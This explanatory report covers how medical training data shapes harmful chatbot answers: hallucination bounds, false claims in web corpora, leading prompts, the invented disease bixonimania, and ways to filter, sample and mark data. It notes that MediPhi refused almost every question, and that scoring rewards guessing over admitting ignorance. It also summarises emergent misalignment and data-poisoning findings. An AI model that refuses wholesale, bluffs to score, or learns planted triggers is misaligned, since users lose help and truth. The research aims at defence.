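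If 5% of a model's answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, that would be weak evidence that the advice was to blame, because training on harmless data can produce similar rates. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. A language model judged 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers to be misaligned. A rate of 27% is well above that, though the studies used different prompts and graders.

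### Why pretraining is different

Fine-tuning results transfer only partly to text from a web crawl, in part because the share of bad text differs. GPT-4o misbehaved only once a quarter of the examples were wrong, while Llama scored 1.8% of the cancer texts in TheBlueScrubs as unsafe. That is also below the 5% at which the internal warning sign appeared, although Llama may have missed many unsafe texts.

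The form of the text also differs. Each fine-tuning example shows an assistant giving bad advice to someone who asked for help, so the model learns how an assistant behaves. A false web page shows only what some website published, so a model may learn from it that sellers praise mushroom supplements without learning that an assistant should mislead people.

The model's existing knowledge may also matter. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) links misalignment to training a model against its own beliefs. GPT-4o had learned a great deal of correct medicine before researchers trained it to give wrong answers. Early in pretraining, a model has no such knowledge for a false claim to contradict, so it may learn the claim as fact. It would then give a wrong answer about a drug, without any wider change in behaviour.

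Later training can undo some of the harm. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on correct health advice after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 training steps, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.5%. This does not show that a few good examples would remove a false medical fact, which is a different kind of error. Good text in pretraining also does not seem to protect a model against bad fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different text about AI, and all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

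Continued pretraining on medical web text falls between the two cases. It uses ordinary pages rather than an assistant's answers, but most of the text is medical, and the model already has medical knowledge that a false page can contradict. It also comes late in training, so a smaller amount of clean text follows to weaken what the model picked up. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training, when builders of medical models usually add pages from a filtered crawl.

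## Why models invent or repeat unsafe clinical advice

A chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose may have learned it from an inaccurate web page during training. It may also have made up the number because its training text barely covers the drug, repeated it from the patient's question, or found it in a web search while answering. These errors look the same to the patient, but better filtering of training pages would prevent only some of them.

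### Facts that the training text barely covers

A model can get facts wrong even if every page in its training text is correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, because nothing else about a person helps to work them out. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a model gets such facts wrong after pretraining. Their proof starts from an easier task than writing, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task are true ones from the training text and half are random errors. A language model can do the task by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability,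 and its mistakes there limit how accurately it can write:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones, so the second term is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero, because while there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss.

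For arbitrary facts, the limit depends on how many facts appear only once. Suppose the training set consists of N questions with correct answers, and a share s of these examples concern a question that appears nowhere else in the set. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question.

The share s matters because it estimates how often a new question will be one that the training set doesn't answer. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, if 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a species new to the list is roughly 20%. The model could reply "I don't know", but a calibrated model does so only about as often as such replies appear in its training text, and they are rare on web pages. It therefore guesses,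 and most of its guesses are wrong.

### An example with drug doses

This example uses a hypothetical training set of 100 million dosing questions, each about a particular drug, disease and kind of patient, and each with the right answer. Twenty million of the questions appear only once, usually because the drug is rare or the patient is unusual, such as a premature baby with kidney failure. The example also assumes that every question has 40 plausible wrong answers and that the model is perfectly calibrated. The second column of figures shows the same case with only a million questions.

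| | 100 million questions | 1 million questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples seen once (s) | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Deduction for the number of wrong answers (2/m) | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Deduction for sampling | 1.5 points | 11.8 points |
| Lowest possible error rate under the formula | 13.5% | 3.2% |

With 100,000 questions, the deduction for sampling would be larger than s, so the theorem would not guarantee any errors, though the model might still get nearly 20% of the questions wrong.

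The errors in this result come from doses that the training text leaves out. A model may well have memorised the 20 million doses that appear once, which serve only to estimate how many others are missing. The error rate is also an average over questions that resemble the training set, in which common drugs come up often. A patient with a rare disease asks mostly about topics that the training text covers poorly, and would get wrong answers far more often than the average suggests.

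The theorem fits real doses less well than it fits birthdays. It assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, but drugs in the same family often have similar doses, and many children's doses depend on weight. A model can learn these patterns and guess better than chance. Doses also tend to be round numbers, so a dose has fewer plausible wrong answers than the 364 wrong dates for a birthday, which makes the deduction 2/m larger.

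An earlier version of the proof, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), covered statements not prompted by questions and did not allow for "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic form of that earlier limit guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption about the probabilities of facts to avoid this. The general idea is more reliable than any particular percentage from these formulas.

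Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model can avoid inventing facts. Their example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. The limit in their theorem applies to models straight after pretraining and counts all errors equally, so a dose that is slightly too low counts the same as one ten times too high.

Removing false pages from a medical corpus can't prevent this kind of error, because the proof already assumes the corpus has none. Adding reliable text on rarely mentioned drugs would help more. Essential AI's medical filter may instead remove such text by discarding tables of doses that appear nowhere else in the crawl.

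### Tests that reward guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exams that builders use to compare medical corpora are scored the same way.

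The researchers propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. For a required confidence t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A model that is 30% sure of a dose earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing on an ordinary test. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points and the same guess loses six on average.

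Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both scoring systems, so the size of the effect is unknown. They reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The change fits their explanation, though other features of the later training could have caused it.

### How often clinical language appears in training text

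In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) compared the medical content of open training corpora with the answers of models trained on them. They studied Dolma, C4 and RedPajama, three general corpora that draw heavily on the web.

The researchers began with 100 abbreviations that doctors used in one American hospital's discharge notes. Abbreviations are close to arbitrary facts, since nobody could work out from the letters alone that "AVSS" means "afebrile, vital signs stable". The researchers wrote a short question about each abbreviation and estimated how many documents in each corpus use it in its medical sense.

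| Abbreviation | Meaning | Uses in the hospital's notes | Documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | Afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| EOMI | Extraocular movements intact (normal eye movements) | 179,351 | 875 |
| PRN | As needed | 1,043,282 | 91,284 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 1,824 | 204,479 |

The correlation between the two counts across all 100 abbreviations was only 0.15, where 1 would mean both counts rank the abbreviations in the same order. The web has plenty of text about a much-researched cancer but very little that uses the shorthand for a routine examination. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got AVSS wrong.

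On a second set of abbreviations, models were more accurate on those that appear more often in the corpora, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. Larger models needed fewer examples. For instance, "AMA" can stand for "advanced maternal age", a meaning found in an estimated 844 documents. The LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters never gave this meaning, while the 33-billion-parameter model was right 77% of the time and the 65-billion-parameter model 94% of the time. A large general model may therefore learn facts that appear too rarely for a small medical model to learn.

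Training on hospital text also helps. MeLLaMA, a medical model whose training included real clinical notes, answered 84% of the 100 questions correctly, compared with 61% for the model it was built from. Few developers can get such notes, and web filters can't select them because they aren't on the web.

### False claims that the corpora repeat

Jia and colleagues then counted pages that support 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. They searched for pages with both keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", close together, and had GPT-4o judge whether each one supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. The support ratio is

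R = supporting pages / (supporting pages + opposing pages)

| Claim | R in Dolma | R in RedPajama | Supporting documents in Dolma (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 54% | 330 |
| Fluoride in drinking water causes cancer | 61% | 56% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy, an alternative diet treatment, works against cancer | 52% | 57% | 7,200 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 25% | 46,000 |
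| Ivermectin, a drug for parasites, works against COVID | 30% | 35% | 27,000 |
| Chelation, a treatment for metal poisoning, works against cancer | 20% | 0% | 780 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 10% | 330 |

The counts are rough because the researchers classified at most 100 pages per claim. The two figures for chelation show how unstable the counts can be. GPT-4o also judged many pages to be neither for nor against the claim, and most of these were low-quality text such as long lists of terms.

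The claim that vaccines cause autism has about 140 times as many supporting documents as the claim that magnets help arthritis, but it also has far more pages that refute it, since few scientists write web pages about why magnets don't help arthritis. Three of the models that Jia and colleagues tested have public training corpora, and none of the three denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which have the highest support ratios. This fits the idea that the balance of false and correct text on a subject matters more than the amount of false text.

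Across all 12 claims, however, the link is weak. A model's tendency to repeat a claim had a correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With only 12 claims, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so this study can't confirm that the ratio matters, though it is a reasonable guess.

The corpora also contain text that disputes true statements. Of the Dolma documents that took a side on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective against measles, 17% disputed that it is, mostly because of personal anecdotes.

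The pages that support false claims come mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few are research papers or medical encyclopaedias. A filter by document type should therefore remove many of them, which supports Essential AI's bans on blogs and news. It would remove fewer articles from commercial health sites, because these often read like reference pages.

A filter that removes patient forums also removes useful language. Research papers were the largest source of medical abbreviations, but 61% of the pages that used "Abx" for antibiotics came from patient forums. A model trained without forums might describe the pharmacology of antibiotics correctly and still misinterpret a patient who writes that the Abx aren't working.

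### Questions that assume something false

The wording of a question can matter as much as the training text. Jia and colleagues asked four general models about each of the 12 claims in two ways. They asked whether there was any evidence for the claim, and they also asked a question that assumed the claim was true, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"

| Response | "Is there any evidence that…?" | "How does…?" |
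|---|---|---|
| Denied the claim | 85% | 54% |
| Supported it | 10% | 31% |
| Neutral | 4% | 13% |

The models and their training were the same in both columns, so the wording of the question alone tripled the share of supportive answers. When asked directly, all four models correctly answered that no reliable evidence supports chelation for cancer. When the question assumed that chelation works, Flan-T5, a Google model trained on C4, answered that doctors use it for cancer. Medical training did not prevent such errors, as medically adapted models supported false claims in 17% of their answers to direct questions and 27% of their answers to leading ones.

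These percentages come from only 48 answers in each column, and the models are now old. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports the same weakness in a different test, in which models did not reliably refuse requests to write medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to spot the error. A patient who asks "how much ivermectin cures COVID?" may therefore get a false answer from a model that would have answered a neutral question correctly.

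### False claims in hospital notes and on Reddit

Clinical style may also make a false claim more convincing to a model. In February 2026, Omar and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that compared how models treat false medical claims in different kinds of text. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a statement from the New York medical school that led the study, describes the three kinds:

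- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation added
- common health myths from Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and checked.

Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports 20 models. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* also reports 20 models, with more than 3.4 million prompts.

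The models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the hospital notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts, according to Dennstädt. One note falsely advised drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and several models treated this as normal guidance. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that they did so even though the prompt asked them to look for incorrect or invented information. A doctor who asked only for a summary might get the false advice back even more often.

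Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concludes in the Mount Sinai statement that a claim's wording influences these models more than its accuracy does. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the hospital notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Doctors picked the Reddit myths because they circulated widely, so the models' training data probably included rebuttals of them. The cold-milk advice had no rebuttals, because two physicians had just made it up. It was also one sentence in a long, otherwise correct document, and it sounds much less alarming than the rectal garlic advice in one of the Reddit posts.

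The scenarios written by physicians are evidence against Klang's reading that clinical style was the main cause. They too were realistic clinical text, but the models accepted few of their false claims. The length of the notes and the obscurity of the claims added to them may explain more of the difference between the notes and the scenarios than style does.

A better test of style keeps the claim the same and changes only the words around it. Omar and colleagues did this with ten kinds of faulty argument. Acceptance rose when the prompt said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim, or warned of serious consequences for anyone who ignored it. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt said that many people supported the claim. Signs of authority therefore have some effect, although a senior doctor's endorsement is different from the style of a discharge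 note. To measure the effect of style alone, researchers would have to put the cold-milk advice into both a discharge note and a Reddit post of the same length.

Next-token training could produce this trust in authority. In ordinary text, a sentence that begins "a senior clinician confirms" is usually followed by agreement, while one that begins "many people believe" is often followed by a correction. A model that learns which words tend to come next would pick up both patterns without being able to check the claims. This explanation is plausible, but Omar and colleagues did not examine any training data.

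### The invented disease

The bixonimania case seems at first to show false web text entering models through training. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented this eye condition, supposedly caused by too much blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and put two fake research papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before other scientists have reviewed it.

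The papers on bixonimania, an invented eye condition, included many clues that they were fake. The first author's name means roughly "lying loser", one paper contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Yet Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000, according to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*.

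In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to training. She describes Common Crawl as the source of most of the data behind language models and says that whatever goes in will come out. But she adds that chatbots now connect to the internet and take in information in real time.

The dates are strong evidence that the earliest answers came from live search. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and the chatbots were describing the disease within weeks. For those answers to have come from training data, Common Crawl would have had to collect and publish the pages in that time, and each company would have had to filter the text, train a model and release it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* applies the same reasoning to news. ChatGPT correctly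 answered a question about the US attack on Caracas two days after it happened, which it could do only by searching.

Other details fit this explanation. Four documents are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger in a model. The chatbots started to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström revealed the experiment, and a chatbot with a search tool could do that as soon as the tool found the new pages. Google said the Gemini results came from an earlier model.

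Some of the questions also named bixonimania, which can lead a chatbot to assume that it exists. Others described only symptoms, and the answers to those are more worrying because a real patient wouldn't know the name. Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after ruling those out and being told about long hours in front of a screen. By 2025, companies had enough time to train new models on the pages, so some later answers may have come from training. Nobody has published a test that would settle this, such as asking the same models with search turned off.

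Researchers at a medical institute in India made the same mistake. Their article in *Cureus*, which the journal later retracted, cited one of the fake papers and treated bixonimania as real. Before the retraction, a corpus builder who accepted only peer-reviewed journals would have collected the article.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause of the false advice | Example | A way to test for it |
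|---|---|---|
| The model learned a false claim in training | Possibly the answers about magnets and arthritis | Turn search off, ask a neutral question, and look for the claim in the training text |
| The training text barely covers the fact | Three different birthdays for one person | Ask several times and see whether the answers differ |
| The false claim is in the prompt | Cold milk in a discharge note | Remove the claim and ask again |
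| A live search found a false page | Probably Copilot on bixonimania | Turn search off and check the dates of the pages it found |

None of these tests is conclusive. A model can give the same invented answer every time, and a leading question may bring out a false claim that the model also learned in training. Outsiders can search the training text of open models such as OLMo, but companies keep the text behind most popular chatbots secret.

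### How often models give wrong advice

Error rates depend heavily on the model. In the study by Omar and colleagues, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers should expect more errors of this kind than the results for large commercial models suggest.

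These rates measure how models handle claims that someone deliberately gave them. Results differ on tests of open-ended advice. On HealthBench's patient-style conversations, OpenAI's scores rose from 32% for GPT-4o to 60% for o3 within about a year. NOHARM, a test released in late 2025, used 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. In 22% of cases, the worst of the 31 models tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm. The best models were safer than general physicians.

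About three-quarters of the errors in NOHARM were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test that the patient needed. This limits what removing false pages from training data can achieve, because a model can make such errors without having been trained on any false page.

Models can give much worse results when ordinary people use them. In a 2025 trial by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios, some with a chatbot and some with whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and chose the right level of care, such as an ambulance or a visit to a family doctor, no more often than people without a chatbot. Part of the problem was that users left out important details, which better training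 text would not supply.

All of these figures come from models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones, so the best chatbots of late 2026 probably make fewer of these mistakes. The Oxford result may change more slowly, because it depends on how people describe their symptoms and what they do with the reply.

### What later training and search can correct

Kalai and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that training on human or automated feedback after pretraining reduces some false answers, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Common myths are the easiest to correct because the people who write the feedback know about them and the training data usually includes the right answer. A wrong dose for a rare drug is much harder to correct because a rater may not notice it.

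Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also lead it to invent more answers. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which this lowered the rate of invented answers at first but raised it later. A builder who fine-tunes a model on thousands of rare doses may therefore need to check whether it starts to invent other doses.

Live search can find this year's guideline when the model learned an old one, and it can look up a drug that the training text hardly mentions. Training can't easily fix either problem. But search helps only when the model uses it, and *Columbia Journalism Review* found that chatbots do so inconsistently. ChatGPT answered a prompt about Caracas correctly, but journalists at another magazine had tried the same prompt and got a worse result. A patient who asks whether a drug is still on the market could get an up-to-date answer one day and an outdated one the next.

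Search also brings in pages that no corpus builder has filtered, as the bixonimania case showed. When search finds nothing useful, a model that learned to guess on tests may guess the answer.

### Tracing an answer to its source pages

Researchers have almost never traced a harmful medical answer to the training pages behind it. Alber and colleagues could attribute their models' harmful text to false articles because they had added those articles themselves and trained matching models without them. Jia and colleagues compared the frequency of claims with models' answers and left tracing individual answers to future work.

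They suggest using influence functions, a mathematical method for estimating how a model's output would change if a page were missing from its training text. In principle, the influence of a page z on an answer a to a question q is

influence(z) = log p(a | q, trained with z) − log p(a | q, trained without z)

Retraining a large model without each page in turn would take far too much computation, so influence functions approximate the effect of removing a page. Even an exact result could be hard to interpret. If a model trained on Dolma generated the claim that vaccines cause autism, removing one of the estimated 46,000 supporting documents would hardly change the answer. Each document's influence would be close to zero, even though together they might have caused the answer. The method is more likely to trace a claim about a supplement that only one website describes, because a single page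 could account for most of what the model learned about it.

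## How medical training data can be checked and repaired

Researchers can rarely trace a model's wrong answer back to a false page in its training data. Checking the text before training is easier, and the simplest check is for doctors to read a random sample.

### How many pages doctors would have to read

Suppose doctors read n random pages and find no faults. If a share p of the whole dataset were faulty, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once p is larger than

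p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so the doctors can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher. The table applies the formula to Essential AI's medical dataset of 81.2 million pages. The reading times assume 250 words a minute, with no time for looking anything up.

| Random pages read, all without a fault | The faulty share could still be | Faulty pages in the dataset | Reading time for one doctor |
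|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 4 million | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 800,000 | 38 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 81,000 | 380 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 800 | 19 years |

Checking a sample of 300 pages takes little work, and it is most useful for showing that a filter is bad. If six of the 300 contained dangerous advice, the true share would probably be between 0.7% and 4.3%, and the builder would know to fix the filter before training. Ruling out small amounts of false text would take an impractically large sample. The last row of the table corresponds to the smallest amount of false text used in the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues, which was still enough to make a model more harmful.

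Doctors also miss some faults. If they catch only a share d of them, the limit rises to about 3/(nd), so doctors who catch half of the wrong doses need to read twice as many pages for the same assurance.

Sampling works much better on one subject at a time. If a dataset has 200,000 pages on vaccines and someone planted 2,000 of them with false claims, a random sample of 300 pages from the whole dataset has less than a 1% chance of including a planted page. A random sample of 300 vaccine pages has a 95% chance, because one in a hundred of those pages was planted.

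A builder can also divide the dataset into groups by label, sample each group and combine the results:

p = Σ wₕ pₕ

where wₕ is a group's share of the dataset and pₕ is the faulty share within it. Suppose 5% of pages have a commercial second label and a fifth of those are faulty, compared with 1% of the rest. Overall, 1.95% of pages are then faulty, and the builder could remove half of the faulty pages by dropping 5% of the dataset.

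### Cutting by safety score

Software can check every page, though less reliably than a doctor. TheBlueScrubs includes Llama's safety score for each text, so developers can drop texts that score below a threshold. Felipe and colleagues used a threshold of 4 when they trained their own model. That threshold would remove about 10% of the texts in the cancer part of the corpus. Dropping only the texts they class as unsafe, which score 2 or lower, would remove 1.8%.

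The score is an average over five grades, so even the stricter threshold keeps some texts that Llama rated as possibly very unsafe. If Llama gives a probability q to grade 1 and the rest to grade 5, then

score = 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

The score stays at 4 or above until q, the probability Llama assigns to the lowest grade, exceeds 25%, and it falls to 2 only when q reaches 75%. A text with a q of 20% scores 4.2 and stays in the corpus. Anyone who repeats the scoring could also store q and reject texts where it exceeds a limit such as 5%.

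Scoring a larger collection takes much more computing time, however. Llama took 27 days on eight GPUs to score the first version of TheBlueScrubs. The second version has 28 times as many tokens, so the same GPUs would need about two years.

The small safety classifier is meant to avoid this cost. It is based on ModernBERT, a model with 149 million parameters, less than 1% of Llama's size. Felipe and colleagues trained it to predict Llama's safety score using 83,636 texts, half of which Llama had scored as unsafe. Its typical error is 0.7 points on the five-point scale, enough to move many texts across a threshold.

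The classifier ranks pairs of texts correctly 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96), judged by Llama's labels, not doctors'. Most of the texts it flags could still be false alarms, because unsafe texts are rare. If the scores of safe and unsafe texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 90% of the unsafe texts also flags about 10% of the safe ones. With 1.8% of texts unsafe, only about one in seven flagged texts would be unsafe, even by Llama's standard.

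A builder with hundreds of billions of tokens can lose a tenth of the good text without much harm, as long as the loss is not concentrated on a few subjects. Accurate pages on overdoses or abortion, for example, could score low and be rejected more often than other pages. Reading a sample of the rejected texts would show whether this had happened.

Asking a model for a grade may also make poor use of what it has learned. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) describes tests of 22 open models on 45,134 clinical claims, 20,611 of which have one of four grades for the strength of the evidence. The researchers could recover the strength of the evidence from the models' internal activity, but not from the models' stated grades. A builder might therefore do better to train a small classifier on that activity than to ask the model for a grade.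 But only one of the sources, the US Preventive Services Task Force, has claims at all four grades, so the classifier might partly learn to recognise a source's style. The claims are also short, which makes them easier to grade than web pages with dozens of statements.

Jia and colleagues point out that large filtering pipelines usually remove profanity or hate speech, and that there has been little research on how to find subtle, disputed medical claims. The safety scores are one of the few attempts to find such claims across a whole medical corpus.

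### Trusted sources and licensed text

A builder can accept text only from trusted sources instead of judging each page. This takes little computation, since crawled pages come with their addresses, but the result depends on how the builder defines "trusted".

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* uses "stable" to mean hard to tamper with. Its supplement lists BookCorpus2, a set of self-published books, as stable because of its checks on quality and copyright. It also lists Books3, which came from a file-sharing site where members voted on uploads. Either collection could still contain a book on curing cancer with diet. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could tamper even with Wikipedia by timing an edit to coincide with a crawl, especially on less popular articles.

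Maslenkova and colleagues defined "high-quality data" more strictly for their corpus, HC4, as text that people wrote and editors reviewed. Yet HC4 includes about 252,000 papers from bioRxiv and medRxiv, preprint servers that post work before peer review. These preprints contain roughly 60 times as many tokens as the corpus's clinical guidelines. This matters because the fake papers on bixonimania were also on a preprint server.

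Maslenkova and colleagues can publish only part of the HC4 corpus because some licences allow commercial use but forbid redistribution. Outsiders therefore can't check all of it, although its text is probably better on average than text from a web crawl.

The main drawback of a strict list is the text it leaves out. HC4 has very little writing for patients, so a model trained only on it would learn from few plain explanations. A better list for a patient-facing model would add national health services, hospitals and patient charities, and record when each page was last reviewed.

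### Marking text with its source

A builder can also keep text of mixed quality and mark where each page came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested this on general web text. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. The model had to predict only the text, not the domain. They left the domains out for the last 10%, because models trained with domains throughout did worse when used without them.

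They compared several versions of a model with 1.6 billion parameters on ten general tests.

| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 160 billion | 55.7% |
| Ordinary text, keeping the 70% with the highest quality scores | 160 billion | 56.0% |
| Ordinary text, longer training | 240 billion | 56.7% |
| Text marked with its domain | 160 billion | 56.7% |

Training with marking gave the same average score as 50% more training without it. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, but they found gains at four model sizes and on three web collections.

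A user can also steer the finished model by putting a web address before the prompt. On a test of common sense, the marked model scored 60.9% when the question followed a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it followed that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic. Gao and colleagues did not test whether a health service's address would make medical answers more accurate. They measured toxicity with a classifier trained on online comments, which would not flag a polite answer that gave the wrong dose.

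Marking worked even when the researchers replaced each address with a meaningless code. They conclude that the mark mainly serves to group pages from the same source. A model could therefore learn that one shop's pages resemble each other without learning that they are unreliable.

Essential AI's labels may not work as well as web addresses. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), only full web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. Marking text can also make models worse at some tasks. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained on marked text did worse on tasks with short prompts, because they were less able to infer the kind of text from a few words. This could affect answers to patients, since many of their questions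 are only a few words long.

### Whether models learn to favour reliable sources

Two experiments tested more directly whether a model gives more weight to a source that has been right before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking invented aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random tags.

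The experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on statements together with questions and answers about the same aliases. The answers always agreed with statements that had the first tag and always contradicted those with the second.
2. The model trained on statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers. The researchers then asked it about these aliases.

After the second stage, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose statements had the reliable tag. Nothing in that stage showed which statements were true, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. The model also learned some of the unreliable statements in the first stage, even though the answers contradicted them. In one test, statements with a tag the model had never seen led to more correct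 answers than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers can't explain why.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from named sources, such as BusinessNews, and varied how often each source was right. The model gave the more reliable source's answer in every condition. Early results were inconclusive when it had to act on that source's description instead of repeating it.

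In both experiments, the models could learn which source was reliable because other training text confirmed its claims. The same could happen with a health service's pages on asthma, since thousands of other pages agree with them. It is much less likely with an obscure supplement that only its sellers write about, because no other text contradicts them. Marking is therefore likely to help least on the subjects where false text has the most influence.

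### Deleting false text or keeping it

The simplest argument for deleting false text is that a model can't learn a wrong dose from a page it never trains on. Marking such a page as false only weakens its influence.

Deletion may also leave more room for correct facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how much knowledge the models stored. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful knowledge fell 20-fold. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, it fell only threefold, so junk seems to do the most damage to rarely repeated facts, such as doses of uncommon drugs. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, and removing the junk would avoid the loss altogether. However, the junk in this experiment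 stood for text with little worth learning, not for false medical claims.

The argument against deleting medical myths from training data is that a model has to recognise a myth to correct it. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, a model trained on both the claim and its rebuttals is better prepared to answer. Filters that remove bad advice from forums also remove examples of patients writing in their own words.

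Deleting pages by keyword can make the balance worse, because a rebuttal contains the same words as the myth. In the Dolma corpus, Jia and colleagues found about 69 pages against the claim that vaccines cause autism for every 31 in favour. A filter that removed every page with "vaccines" near "autism" would delete more than two rebuttals for each page that supports the claim. A good filter has to recognise what a page claims, and existing filters are weak at this.

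No published experiment appears to have compared medical models trained on text in which myths were deleted, marked or rebutted. In the test by Gao and colleagues, marking text did better (56.7%) than deleting text with low quality scores (56.0%). But their text had already passed a filter based on the same score, so little bad text remained to delete.

The best way to handle flawed text probably depends on the kind of error. A wrong dose teaches a model nothing useful, and neither do sales pages for a supplement that nobody else writes about, so a builder should delete both. A well-known myth is worth keeping when the corpus also has plenty of good rebuttals, and a forum question is worth keeping even if its replies are not.

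### Rewriting pages

A language model could, in principle, make that last kind of repair by keeping a patient's question and writing a better reply. Felipe and colleagues suggest rewriting TheBlueScrubs texts to reduce noise and improve coherence, but did not test this.

In the French project by Huang and colleagues, a checking model flagged invented facts in 9% of rewritten documents, and rewriting turned an employee's casual advice about essential oils into what looked like a pharmacist's guidance. A builder could run such a check on every document and discard the ones it flags. If the flagged 9% were only nine-tenths of the documents with invented facts, the check would miss another 1%, or about 136,000 of the 13.6 million documents.

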